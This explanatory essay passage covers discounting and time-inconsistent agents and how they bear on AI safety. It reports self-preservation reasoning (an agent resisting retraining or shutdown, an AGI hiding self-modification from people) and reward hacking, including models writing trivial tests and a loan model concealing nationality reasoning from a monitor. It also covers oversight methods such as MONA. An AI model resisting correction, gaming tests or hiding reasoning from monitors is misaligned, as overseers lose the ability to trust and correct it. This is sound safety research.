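If a person's reward is frozen as it stands today, the impatient objective soon stops counting. *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* objects that this would almost erase short-term pleasures from the person's future. Giving both objectives the same slow discount has the opposite fault, since it makes short-term pleasures far more important in long-term plans than they were before. Pitis suggests a compromise in which the agent gradually shifts from its old weights toward the present ones and accepts a little inconsistency.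 The right choice depends on whether the person regards the short-term wish as a lapse or as part of a good life, which can't be determined from the discount factors alone.

Engineers create such mixtures when they give each part of a reward its own γ. The language-model experiments did this by using a high factor for correct answers and a low one for repetition. Each token's credit is then a sum of rewards discounted at different rates from that token onwards, so the discounting starts again at every step. The experiments measured accuracy and style of reasoning, not whether the models learned to put anything off.

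### Simulations with general discount functions

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested the theory on a planner that had an exact model of its environment. At each step it could collect 4 points or continue along a path that gave 1,000 points after six steps. They ran it for 200 steps and counted how often it departed from the plan it had made one step earlier.

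With exponential discounting, they found no such departures at any γ. The planner earned 792 points when γ was 0.4 or less and 33,000 when it was 0.6 or more. They found none with power discounting either. That planner collected small rewards for about the first 100 steps, then began to pursue the large one, and eventually pursued only that, for a total of 15,412 points. Its behaviour changed greatly with age, but each change was consistent with its earlier discount weights.

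They tried hyperbolic discounting with 11 values of κ, the steepness written as k above. The planner was consistent at ten of them, but at κ = 1.8 it departed from its plan at all 200 steps. Each time, it planned to take the small reward once more and then go to the large one, so it never went. Inconsistent weights can thus go unnoticed until a task offers a pair of rewards that makes the agent reverse its plan.

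The value κ = 1.8 is unreliable. Lamont and colleagues report that higher values of κ made the planner more far-sighted, but in their printed formula, higher values make it less far-sighted. By that formula, the 1,000 points would be worth about 100 at κ = 1.8, easily enough to make the planner set off at once. The run illustrates endless postponement, but the published settings do not explain it.

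Moghimi and colleagues compared two agents on 50 Atari video games. Both approximated hyperbolic discounting with a mixture of exponential factors. The inconsistent agent restarted the discounting at every step, as an earlier method does. The consistent agent tracked the time since the start and adjusted the mixture accordingly, much as Pitis proposes for combined objectives. Over three runs per game, the consistent agent did better in 39 of the 50 games, with a median improvement of 18% and a mean of 40%. It kept a considerable advantage when the inconsistent agent also had access to the elapsed time, so that access does not explain the difference.

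Consistency may not explain all of it either. As a game goes on, the consistent agent's mixture shifts towards its highest discount factor, so the agent becomes more patient, while the other agent starts each step as impatient as before. The two therefore differ in effective horizon as well as consistency, and a longer horizon alone can raise a game score.

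## Commitment against one's future preferences

An agent that foresees a reversal of its preferences can prepare for it. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus tells his crew to tie him to the mast and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz used these lines as the motto of his article on inconsistent planning, which describes two ways to prepare. A person can precommit by removing later options or setting a penalty for choosing them. Strotz did this by taking his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he lost some interest. Someone who cannot precommit can plan consistently, by choosing the best plan among those they will follow.

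Sophisticated people foresee that their preferences will reverse, and naive people do not. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) traces this distinction to Strotz and to Robert Pollak's 1968 work. A committed agent is a sophisticated one that has also found a way to bind its later self.

### Successive selves as players in a game

Lattimore and Hutter treat an agent with changing discount weights as a series of players, each of whom chooses the action at one step. In their three-step example, the first player gives weights of 2, 1 and 2 to rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3, while the second gives weights of 3 and 1 to rewards at steps 2 and 3. The first player can take a sure 4 points immediately, or take 1 point and leave the next choice to the second player.

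| Plan | Rewards at steps 1, 2, 3 | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure reward | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| Move on, then take 3 points early | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Move on, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive agent moves on, hoping for the plan worth 9, but its second self takes the 3 points early, which leaves the first self with a value of 5. A sophisticated agent works backwards from the second self's choice, sees that moving on leads to 5, and takes the sure 8. A committed agent moves on, forces its second self to wait, and gets 9.

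If the tempting reward at step 2 drops from 3 points to 1, the second self prefers to wait, so the sophisticated agent can safely move on. The agent gains because one of its options has become worse, which never happens to an agent with one consistent set of weights. Lattimore and Hutter use this to prove that no single set of weights can reproduce everything a sophisticated agent does.

The sophisticated agent's plan is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. At every point the agent could reach, including points that the plan avoids, no self can gain by changing its own action while the later selves keep to theirs. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one such equilibrium exists for any discount weights if the agent has finitely many actions and observations, rewards are bounded, and the value of everything after step t shrinks to zero as t grows. They first set all rewards after some date to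 zero, which makes the game finite and solvable by working backwards. As they move this date later, they can pick a sequence of solutions that agree on more and more of the early choices. These solutions converge to a policy that is an equilibrium of the full game, because choices in the distant future hardly affect any given self's value.

There can be several equilibria with different values. In the task with exits worth 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, a naive agent with a rolling horizon of two steps never takes an exit, while a sophisticated agent with the same horizon always takes one. The sophisticated agent moves on if it expects its next self to take the next exit, because that exit is worth more, and exits now if it expects its next self to move on, because anything later is beyond its horizon. There are thus two equilibria. In the one where odd-numbered selves exit, the first self gets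 1/2, and in the one where even-numbered selves exit, it gets 2/3.

Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self could choose the better equilibrium because it moves first, but this works only if the second self understands the move in the same way. Asheim (1997) argues more generally that consistent planning requires a stricter definition than subgame perfection. Lattimore and Hutter see the problem as another reason to use time-consistent discounting.

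### When foresight makes things worse

O'Donoghue and Rabin show that sophistication can reduce or increase the harm from inconsistent preferences. In their examples, a person counts the present in full and everything later at half its value. A cinema shows films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 on four successive Saturdays. In one version the person has a single ticket, and in the other they must miss one film to write a report.

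| | Time-consistent person | Naive person | Sophisticated person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film seen with the single ticket | 13 | 8 | 3 |
| Film missed to write the report | 3 | 13 | 5 |

The naive person keeps putting off the report, each time expecting to write it the following week, and misses the best film. The sophisticated person foresees this and writes it on the second Saturday. With the ticket, foresight leads to a worse result. On the third Saturday, either person would choose the film worth 8 now over one worth 13 next week, which counts as only 6.5. The sophisticated person knows this, so on the second Saturday they would compare 5 now with 8 next week, which counts as 4, and use the ticket. Foreseeing this too, they use it on the first Saturday for the film worth 3.

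Even a slight bias towards the present can cause large losses in such tasks. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that only naive people risk these losses when the cost comes first, and only sophisticated people do when the reward comes first.

### The price of commitment

The most value an agent would give up to bind its later self is the value of its best plan minus the value it expects without commitment, both measured with its current discount weights.

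| Example | Value with commitment | Expected value without it | Most the agent would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three-step choice | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| The single cinema ticket | 6.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| The exits, if the next self will move on | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| The option for which operators later lower γ from 0.99 to 0.9 | 2.70 | 0 | 2.70 |

The last row shows the earlier example of an agent that can give up 1 point now for the option to choose, ten steps later, between 1 point immediately and 5 points after another 20 steps. If the agent knows that its operators will lower γ before it chooses, it refuses the option and gets nothing. If it could keep γ at 0.99, the option would be worth 3.70 − 1 = 2.70 points.

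A sophisticated agent would give up these amounts of value to commit to its plan. A naive agent expects to follow its plan anyway, so it would give up nothing. In the three-step choice, it turns down a commitment that would raise its value from 5 to 9.

An agent with time-consistent discounting gains nothing by committing to a plan, because its later self will do what its present self wants. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for such an agent, the best plan, choosing afresh at every step and any equilibrium all have the same value. But an agent with time-inconsistent discounting can also gain nothing from commitment. The sophisticated person with a report to write has no reason to commit on the first Saturday, because they will write it on the second, which is already the plan they like best.

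Binding oneself also has a drawback, because circumstances may change. Strotz thinks this is why people do not commit themselves more often, and notes that they also pay to keep their options open. In the three-step choice, suppose the 3 points at step 3 disappear with probability p, and a committed agent must wait for them regardless. Commitment is then worth 9 − 6p, so the sure 8 is better if p is greater than 1/6.

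### A foreseen change of horizon

The agent facing a lower γ has consistent preferences of its own, and its operators create the conflict. An argument about AI systems generalises from this case:

1. The agent plans, choosing actions by comparing what they will lead to.
2. It has preferences about what happens after some future date.
3. It expects a different horizon to govern its choices from that date, because of retraining or deployment.
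4. It can influence whether or how this change happens.
5. It therefore has a reason to resist the change, or to act before it takes effect.

An agent has a reason to commit against a change in its horizon if the new horizon would lead to choices that are worse by its present standard, but that reason may be very weak. Its strength is the most the agent would give up to make the commitment, which is nothing when both horizons favour the same actions.

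How strongly an agent resists a change to its discount factor depends largely on how far ahead it looks now. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the change is 20 steps away, an agent with γ = 0.99 would give up at most about 71 points of reward to prevent a switch to 0.9, and at most about 82 to prevent a switch to 0.999. An agent with γ = 0.9 would give up at most 1.2 points to prevent a switch to 0.99, because it gives little weight to anything after the change. Lengthening the horizon of a short-sighted system should therefore meet less resistance than shortening the horizon of a far-sighted one.

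If the agent cannot prevent the change, it may still act while the old horizon applies. In the option example, this only means turning down an investment. In other tasks, it could mean using up resources or making an irreversible choice.

The premise about preferences is the hardest to establish for a trained network. Training puts no direct pressure on the network to care about what happens after an episode ends, but it could still learn a goal that extends further, as the gold-coin collector does in Carlsmith's example. Retraining that shortened such a model's horizon would set back its long-term goal.

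Experiments on language models give mixed evidence of stable preferences over time. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and other amounts after 1 to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve closely fitted GPT-4o's answers. As models grew larger, hyperbolic curves fitted better and exponential curves fitted worse. Taken literally, this would mean that larger models have inconsistent preferences over time and so sometimes have a reason to bind themselves. But the main analysis left out models whose answers did not form a consistent curve, and *Sparks of Rationality* found no orderly discounting in most of the models it tested.

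*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* also reports a test of planning, in which 30 models were given a deadline and chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters chose the larger sum about half the time, mainly according to the order of the options. Several frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, chose correctly in 95 to 100% of cases. The failure of small models is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the argument for stronger ones. But choosing money that arrives before a deadline requires much less than caring about one's later preferences, and the test gave models no chance to protect those preferences.

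The agent must also expect the change. Lattimore and Hutter's sophisticated agent knows the weights it will use at every future step. A network would need to know that people plan to retrain it and roughly how retraining will change its choices. Deployment alone may change nothing, since judging a network by a longer horizon does not give it one. Engineers can also shift a model's choices without retraining. In the Qwen model, adding a fixed pattern to the internal activity of one layer multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. A model could foresee this shift only if it knew that engineers planned it.

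A model influences its own training whenever the updates depend on its behaviour. It might therefore avoid behaviour that it expects people to train away, but only if it can connect its present actions with later updates. A system that can edit its own code or persuade its operators has more direct ways to influence its future preferences.

Operators can weaken the agent's reason to resist by compensating it. *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* discusses regularly changing a discounting agent's utility function while giving it enough extra utility to make up for the change. In the option example, this would take about 2.98 points at step 10, which are worth 2.70 at the start. With less, the agent would still prefer to prevent the change, and with more, it would have a reason to cause it. Operators would therefore need to know quite precisely how much the agent expects to lose. They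 can calculate this here only because the example states all of the agent's preferences.

### An AGI that disagrees with its later self

A system may need to deal with its later preferences even if nobody retrains it. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad human-level abilities or better, whose discounting is time-inconsistent. They argue that if an AGI's utility function emerges unpredictably, its discounting will almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. An AGI that takes its values from people could also inherit their inconsistency.

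Training does not pick reward functions at random, which weakens the argument from emergence just as it weakens predictions of power-seeking based on counting reward functions. The training objective may also discount exponentially or not at all. The argument from human values is stronger because people do sometimes reverse their plans, though less reliably than simple hyperbolic models predict.

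Miller and Yampolskiy describe how such an AGI could rewrite its utility function. If it gives a reward t periods away the weight 1/(1+t), it can switch to 1/(1+t+m), where m is the number of periods since the switch. In their example, the AGI will have to choose on Tuesday between a reward of 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values these at 8 and 10, so it wants to wait. Without the change, it would value them at 16 and 15 on Tuesday and take the 16. If it rewrites its function on Monday, m = 1 on Tuesday, so the values are still 8 and 10 and it waits.

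An AGI that can't or won't fix its preferences might bind its later self in other ways. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it could reduce that self's intelligence, resources or information, so that the later self would trust the old plan more than its own judgment. They acknowledge that this is dangerous for the AGI and fails if the later self faces more situations than the plan can cover. An AGI might also delay fixing its preferences to keep people from learning that it can modify itself.

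Miller and Yampolskiy do not estimate how likely these possibilities are. An AGI that can safely rewrite its preferences would have little reason to disable itself instead. It has more reason to bind itself if its creators have blocked changes to its utility function but left it free to control its memory or computing power. Miller and Yampolskiy recommend that programmers choose time-consistent preferences if they can, which would remove this source of conflict but not the conflict that arises when operators later change γ.

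### Would an agent remove its own discounting?

A commenter on *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* expects self-modifying agents to correct their discounting quickly wherever it interferes with their goals. The commenter notes that a little education leads most investors to lengthen their horizons by a factor of 10 to 100. One reply is that steep discounting may be part of what the agent wants, in which case a more patient version of itself would pursue the wrong goal.

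The answer depends on what the discounting is for. The investors presumably wanted a comfortable old age all along and learned that saving more would help. Similarly, an agent that uses a low γ as a rule of thumb for an uncertain future could raise it on learning that the future is safer than it thought. But an agent whose goal includes γ = 0.9 values 5 points received 20 steps from now at 0.61 points today. If it changed γ to 0.99 and waited for those points instead of taking 1 point now, it would lose 0.39 points by its present standard.

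An agent with hyperbolic preferences has a reason to remove the inconsistency in them, but doing so would not make it patient all at once. In Miller and Yampolskiy's account, the AGI's new utility function preserves the discount weights it has on the day of the change, including the steep drop over the first few periods. People therefore cannot rely on a capable system to correct a horizon they set too short.

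Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that a perfect planner keeps its goals if it foresees the effects of modifying itself and judges them by its current goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) extended the analysis to imperfect agents. It found that the ability to self-modify does not increase the worst-case loss of a perfect optimiser with the wrong discount factor. For an agent that uses γ = 0.9 but is judged by γ = 0.99, the paper's approximate formula gives a loss of 87 points out of a possible 100, and this loss does not grow over time.

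The worst case is different for an agent whose choices can fall short of the best by a small value ε. Its loss after t steps of possible self-modification can reach ε/γ^(t−1), up to the limit of 1/(1−γ). With ε = 0.01, it can reach that limit in about 67 steps at γ = 0.9 and about 920 at γ = 0.99. A modification that ruins everything after a distant date loses almost no value by the agent's present standard, so the agent may accept it by mistake. A short horizon thus weakens an agent's reason to resist retraining, but it also weakens its reason to avoid harmful changes to itself. The model assumes that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody corrects it, so real systems may do much better.

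### Agents that distrust their later selves

An agent's present and future selves can fail to cooperate even when they share a goal and discount in the ordinary way. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes a man who works late every night because he doesn't believe he will work hard tomorrow, even if he rests. The late nights make him less productive, but each one seems sensible given what he expects of himself. The post also constructs an agent whose selves share one reward and correctly predict one another, yet keep to a poor routine because they expect later selves to punish any departure from it.

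A simple version has three actions, worth 0, 1 and 2 points per step, with γ = 0.9. Each self chooses the action worth 1 as long as every earlier self has done so. If any self departs, all later selves choose 0. Keeping to the routine is worth 10 points, while taking 2 points once and then getting nothing is worth only 2. So no self departs, although choosing 2 at every step would be worth 20. This agent would give up as much as 10 points to bind its later selves to choosing 2, even though it discounts consistently.

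Lattimore and Hutter's result that the price is zero does not apply here because the routine is not a subgame-perfect equilibrium. After a departure, any later self would do better by choosing 2 than by carrying out the punishment, so the threat is not credible. The post replies that people carry out costly punishments, and suggests that an agent's self-image could make such threats credible. Training could also leave a similar threat in place, because if a policy never departs from its routine during training, training never tests whether its later selves would punish a departure and cannot correct what they would do.

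## Short-sighted training as a safety measure

An agent that gives no weight to anything after the present step has no reason to constrain its later choices, resist retraining or disable an off switch. Some researchers therefore propose myopic training, which sets γ_train to 0 so that each action gets credit only for its immediate reward, even though people want good results over months or years. This training alone would produce an agent that always takes 1 point now over 5 points in 20 steps, so any foresight has to come from another source.

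*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", uses an overseer, either a person or another system, to rate each action by how useful it is likely to be later. The method aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that takes at least two steps. For example, an agent might write an easy test for itself and then pass it.

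### Moving the long horizon to the overseer

Ordinary training learns about later reward from what actually happens. MONA instead favours the action that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, the overseer's forecast of how much action a in state s improves later prospects. The agent still works through whole episodes during training. The software then cuts each recorded episode into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and updates the policy on every step separately.

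An agent can take 1 point now or wait 20 steps for 5 points. An overseer who judges by γ = 0.99 and foresees the later reward gives waiting an approval of 4.09, so the agent waits even though its own γ is 0. If the overseer thinks the 5 points have only a one-in-five chance of arriving, the approval drops to 0.82 and the agent takes the single point, even if the 5 points would always have arrived.

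The method's safety comes from the same limitation. Suppose the agent could get the 5 points by tampering with a sensor, starting with a step that looks pointless to the overseer. Ordinary training would reinforce that step once the agent got the points, but MONA would not, because the overseer sees no use in the step and so does not approve it. The overseer can block a harmful plan this way without recognising it as harmful.

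Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, the agent behaves optimally over the whole task. But someone must already know those values, as with shaping based on the optimal values. A more useful result is that if approval is based on the value of an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state, so it can surpass the person whose judgement it relies on.

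In their analysis, the agent has an incentive at each step to influence the current state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. It can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

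In the first setting, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a short Python problem and then a program to solve it. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. (The prompt told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at such problems for training to improve it.)

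After about 500 updates of ordinary training, the model answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and a program that returned the list unchanged. Omitting the sort saved eight characters, worth 0.016 points under the length penalty. The MONA-trained model called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher measured reward, but MONA produced better results on high-quality tests that neither model had seen.

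The second setting was a loan decision. The same Gemini model summarised an invented application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. By design, the rewarded decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

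With ordinary training, the model made nearly perfect decisions, and the average monitor penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The model had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants, who were always rejected in the data, than for Welsh ones. When the researchers switched only the nationality, the model's score fell sharply. MONA scored about 0.4, and the switch did not affect its score. The researchers ran each method five times.

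In one experiment, the ordinarily trained model concealed its reasoning about nationality even though the researchers had accidentally rewarded mentions of it. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training began, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide its reasoning.

The third setting was a 4-by-4 grid where the agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box adds 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01, so the agent can score higher by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent did the task as intended. Longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. When random noise was added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with considerable noise, it performed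 well at some horizons without blocking the camera.

The approval in the grid experiment came from a policy that already solved the task as intended. The experiment is therefore a good test of the short horizon, but it gives little evidence about whether people could supply such approval.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) looked at that second question by training simple classifiers to provide the approval. One predicted the chance of intended behaviour and the other the chance of hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two predictions. The first two rows below come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released for agents trained with PPO. The third is Heath's best run with calibrated classifiers.

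| Training | Hacks the reward | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath's agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the others, and most of the settings had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The absence of hacking is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath confirmed the contrast between the first two rows using the released data, without repeating the full training, and did not cover the two language-model settings.

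### Approval that depends on outcomes

Checking what happens is an obvious way to improve a forecast. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by passing each summary to a frozen copy of the model and using the reward for that copy's decision as the approval. The hack returned, with the agent learning to write summaries that didn't mention nationality but led the frozen model to decide by it. The credit for a summary still depended on the outcome, although the agent's own later decision no longer affected it.

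They therefore rank methods of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest method, the overseer asks whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. This limits the agent to plans that the overseer could carry out. Their main experiments instead use a forecast of how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task, which allows plans that the overseer can understand but would not have thought of.

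A prediction market might forecast better still, but its traders could notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it. At the far end of the ranking, the overseer watches the real episode and calculates the same credit as ordinary training, which restores the long horizon even though γ_train is still 0 in the code. An approval model fitted to past outcomes would have much the same problem, since it would act as the critic in an actor-critic algorithm.

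The remedy is for the overseer to judge each action without considering outcomes beyond its immediate result. One reply to *MONA*, a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, recommends showing the overseer of a computer-using agent the screen that follows each action. This would let the overseer catch simple errors, such as clicking the wrong link, while giving the agent little added opportunity for long plans.

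Short-sighted training does not stop an agent from manipulating its overseer within a single step. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a post by supporters of short-sighted agents, gives the example of an agent that plans a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. An overseer who reads the novel may be persuaded by it and approve, but can't judge it properly without reading it. The post suggests separating the approval from the action's effect on the overseer, but accepts that this can't be done perfectly because any useful description of the action also influences the person reading it.

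### What the overseer cannot foresee

MONA gives up good plans that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later considered it brilliant. A program trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning that move, because an overseer would not have approved it.

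A surprising move that wins at Go is a good move, because winning is what the players want. In a task with a flawed reward, a surprising plan with a high score could be a discovery or a hack, and people may be unable to tell which. MONA makes most sense where an undetected hack would do more harm than a missed discovery. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of the time, which they thought could do only limited damage, and recommended better monitoring instead.

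Overseers can recover some of the lost performance by spending more effort on each forecast. They can commission research during training that would take far too long once the agent is deployed, or they can ask the agent to explain its plan. An explanation helps the overseer understand a good idea, but it also gives the agent another way to make a bad idea look good.

Engineers can also give the agent a rolling horizon of M steps and add an approval for what follows. But the agent's later choices then affect the credit for its earlier ones, which makes the incentives harder to predict. A longer horizon may not improve performance either. In one three-step example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points in total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

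The size of a step matters as much as the number of steps. In the coding task, an agent can write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. This takes only one step, so MONA does nothing to discourage it, though the penalty on long programs did. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the largest step that people can evaluate accurately. They argue that hacks within one step are usually easier to detect and less dangerous than hacks spread over many.

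### Short-sighted agents that still act for the future

An agent that cares only about its present reward may still have reason to act as though it cared about the future. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. The goal is an agent that always presses the button, because refusing means giving up reward now for more later. A deceptive agent might make the same trade by behaving well in training so that it can pursue other goals after deployment.

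Suppose the agents in successive episodes all reason alike. If an agent presses the button, it can infer that its predecessor probably pressed it too, which leaves it with 1 − 10 = −9 points. If it refuses, it can infer that its predecessor also refused, and it gets 0. The agent may therefore refuse for the sake of its own present reward, even though its choice cannot change what its predecessor did.

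Uncertainty about time can have the same effect. If pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, an agent that doesn't know the current step may lose points itself, and it should refuse if it thinks the chance of this is above 10%. In another of the post's examples, an agent gives up a point to benefit an earlier version of itself because it suspects that the earlier version is simulating it to decide whether the agent should exist.

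In reply, the post proposes building agents that ignore such considerations. They would weigh only what their own action causes and never doubt which step they are at. But such an agent might have a reason to change itself, because agents that cooperate in these situations often earn more. A later comment on the post argues that policy-gradient training already favours pressing the button, because it compares actions and pressing earns an extra point whatever the predecessor did.

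A short horizon also doesn't determine an agent's goals. A perfectly short-sighted agent could have the goal of never pressing the button, or the goal of doing well in training, which would make it look safe there. According to the post, the second goal is unlikely to develop because it is more complicated than most goals that training might produce. These arguments all concern idealised reasoners.

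Farquhar and colleagues raise the related worry in their blog post that an agent that reasons about its own goals might choose a single action that commits its later selves to them. MONA gives the agent no incentive to do this, but cannot rule it out. A commenter compares the steps of a MONA agent to generations in an economic model, each of which pursues its own interests and may try to constrain the next. The reply is that a competent overseer should keep the steps working towards the same plan, though a bad enough overseer might not.

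### Selection among trained agents

Long-run incentives can also return through a second process that chooses between learners. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. The agent cannot see that action, and receives these rewards:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
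|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns an agent half a point now but loses it 1 point at the next step. The agent should therefore defect if its γ is below 0.5 and cooperate if it is above. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so cooperation would show that something other than the discount factor was rewarding long-run effects.

Agents trained with a basic policy-gradient method almost always learned to defect. Adding population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, often led them to cooperate when populations were large and selection was frequent. An agent that keeps cooperating earns 0 per step while one that keeps defecting earns −0.5, so selection can favour the cooperator even though each agent's own updates favour defection.

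Selection had this effect even when it happened after every step and was based only on the latest reward, because an agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated before and so tends to be in a better position. This correlation between current and past actions can also mislead a learner without any selection. In 10 of 30 runs with Q-learning, which here kept an average reward for each action, agents with γ = 0 mostly cooperated. They usually repeated their previous action, so they mainly experienced cooperation after cooperation and defection after defection. Without starting conditions chosen to encourage this, the agents always defected.

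Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose recommendations changed readers' interests and affected which readers stayed. Selecting among 20 recommenders for accuracy made them accurate sooner, but also made the mix of readers and their interests change faster. Because the researchers built this influence into the simulation, the results are evidence about the effect of selection, not about how strongly real services change their users.

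The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner receives the benefit of its investment. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level without selection, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time with ten learners and selection at every step. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes in the news simulation. The readers had come to differ between copies, so the best recommendations in one copy could be wrong in another.

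Developers could create a similar outer loop around MONA by training many models and keeping the one with the best results. Suppose 1 model in 100 learns a multi-step hack that scores higher than any honest strategy. Choosing the highest scorer among 100 models would then select a hacking model about 63% of the time, although no update rewarded the hack as a plan. A single selection from a few models should be much less risky, since Krueger and colleagues found less cooperation with smaller populations and less frequent selection. Developers could also select models by the overseer's approval, or by trusted checks like the separate tests in the coding task. Such checks are hardest to find where MONA would be most useful, in tasks whose outcomes people cannot evaluate reliably.

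## What time horizon a trained model carries into deployment

Developers choose γ_train and which trained models to keep, but they can't tell from either choice how far ahead the finished model will look. The question is easy to confuse because people use "horizon" for at least four different time spans.

### Four time spans

Two of the factors that determine a model's time horizon are part of training itself, namely the discount factor γ_train and the episode length. Developers nearly always train language models with γ = 1, so only episode length limits their training horizon.

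METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses "time horizon" for the length of task that a model can complete. According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by the blogger foxphilip, METR times human experts on tasks that take from a few seconds to several hours or more, estimates how a model's chance of success depends on the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. The tasks behind the original figures mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. The figure was about one hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

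Those 27 hours are the time a person would need. A model may finish the same work much faster, and its goals need not extend 27 hours ahead.

| Time span | Measured in | How people can find it out |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor γ_train | Weight lost per step | Read it from the training settings |
| Length of a training episode | Steps or clock time | Work out which actions share a reward |
| Length of task the model can complete | Hours of skilled human work | Test the model on timed tasks |
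| Reach of the model's goals | Time into the future | Infer it from behaviour |

A developer might train a model at γ = 1 in one-hour episodes and find that it completes tasks that take a person 27 hours. The developer would still not know whether the model optimizes only for its current reply or also for outcomes over the next ten years.

### Shah's argument from short episodes

Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, thinks catastrophic misalignment is possible but doesn't expect it by default, partly because of the length of training episodes. He gave this view in a June 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, speaking for himself and not for the company.

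Shah accepts that developers could easily, by accident, train a model to deceive them. But he thinks they will run reinforcement learning over attempts that last "a week or a month at most", not a year. He therefore expects a model that takes every opportunity to score well by the end of that period, whereas taking over the world would serve only a much longer-range goal.

An agent that values reward only within an episode has less reason to resist shutdown as the episode nears its end. Suppose it earns 1 point a day for 30 days, with no discounting (γ = 1). After day 1 it would give up at most 29 points to avoid being shut down, after day 25 at most 5, and after day 30 none. If the agent had no end date and still didn't discount, there would be no such limit.

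But the calculation limits only what the agent would sacrifice, not what it could achieve in a month. If METR's trend continued, then less than ten months after November 2026 models would be able to complete tasks that take a person a working month (about 170 hours). A capable enough model might need no more than a month to do something irreversible.

Shah also grants that deception learned on short tasks might generalise to long ones. He calls the danger plausible because he knows of no argument that rules it out. He puts little weight on how well current models behave, because his original worries were about systems whose reasoning people cannot follow.

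Even if Shah is right, a model that pursues short-term reward is still misaligned. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that models that mainly aim to do well in training and evaluation will do good work only where someone might check it. If reviewers score a piece of safety research after a week, but its worst flaw would take a year to appear, a model aiming for a high score has no reason to fix the flaw.

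### How a short horizon could grow

Short episodes do not guarantee short-range goals, as Carlsmith's example of the gold-coin collector showed. Carlsmith also points out that developers already use short episodes to teach concern for the distant future. For example, they train a model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb would not go off for ten years, although the training episode may be a single conversation. This is good evidence that short episodes can produce behaviour with long-run benefits, but weaker evidence about goals, because the model may have learned only to refuse requests about bombs.

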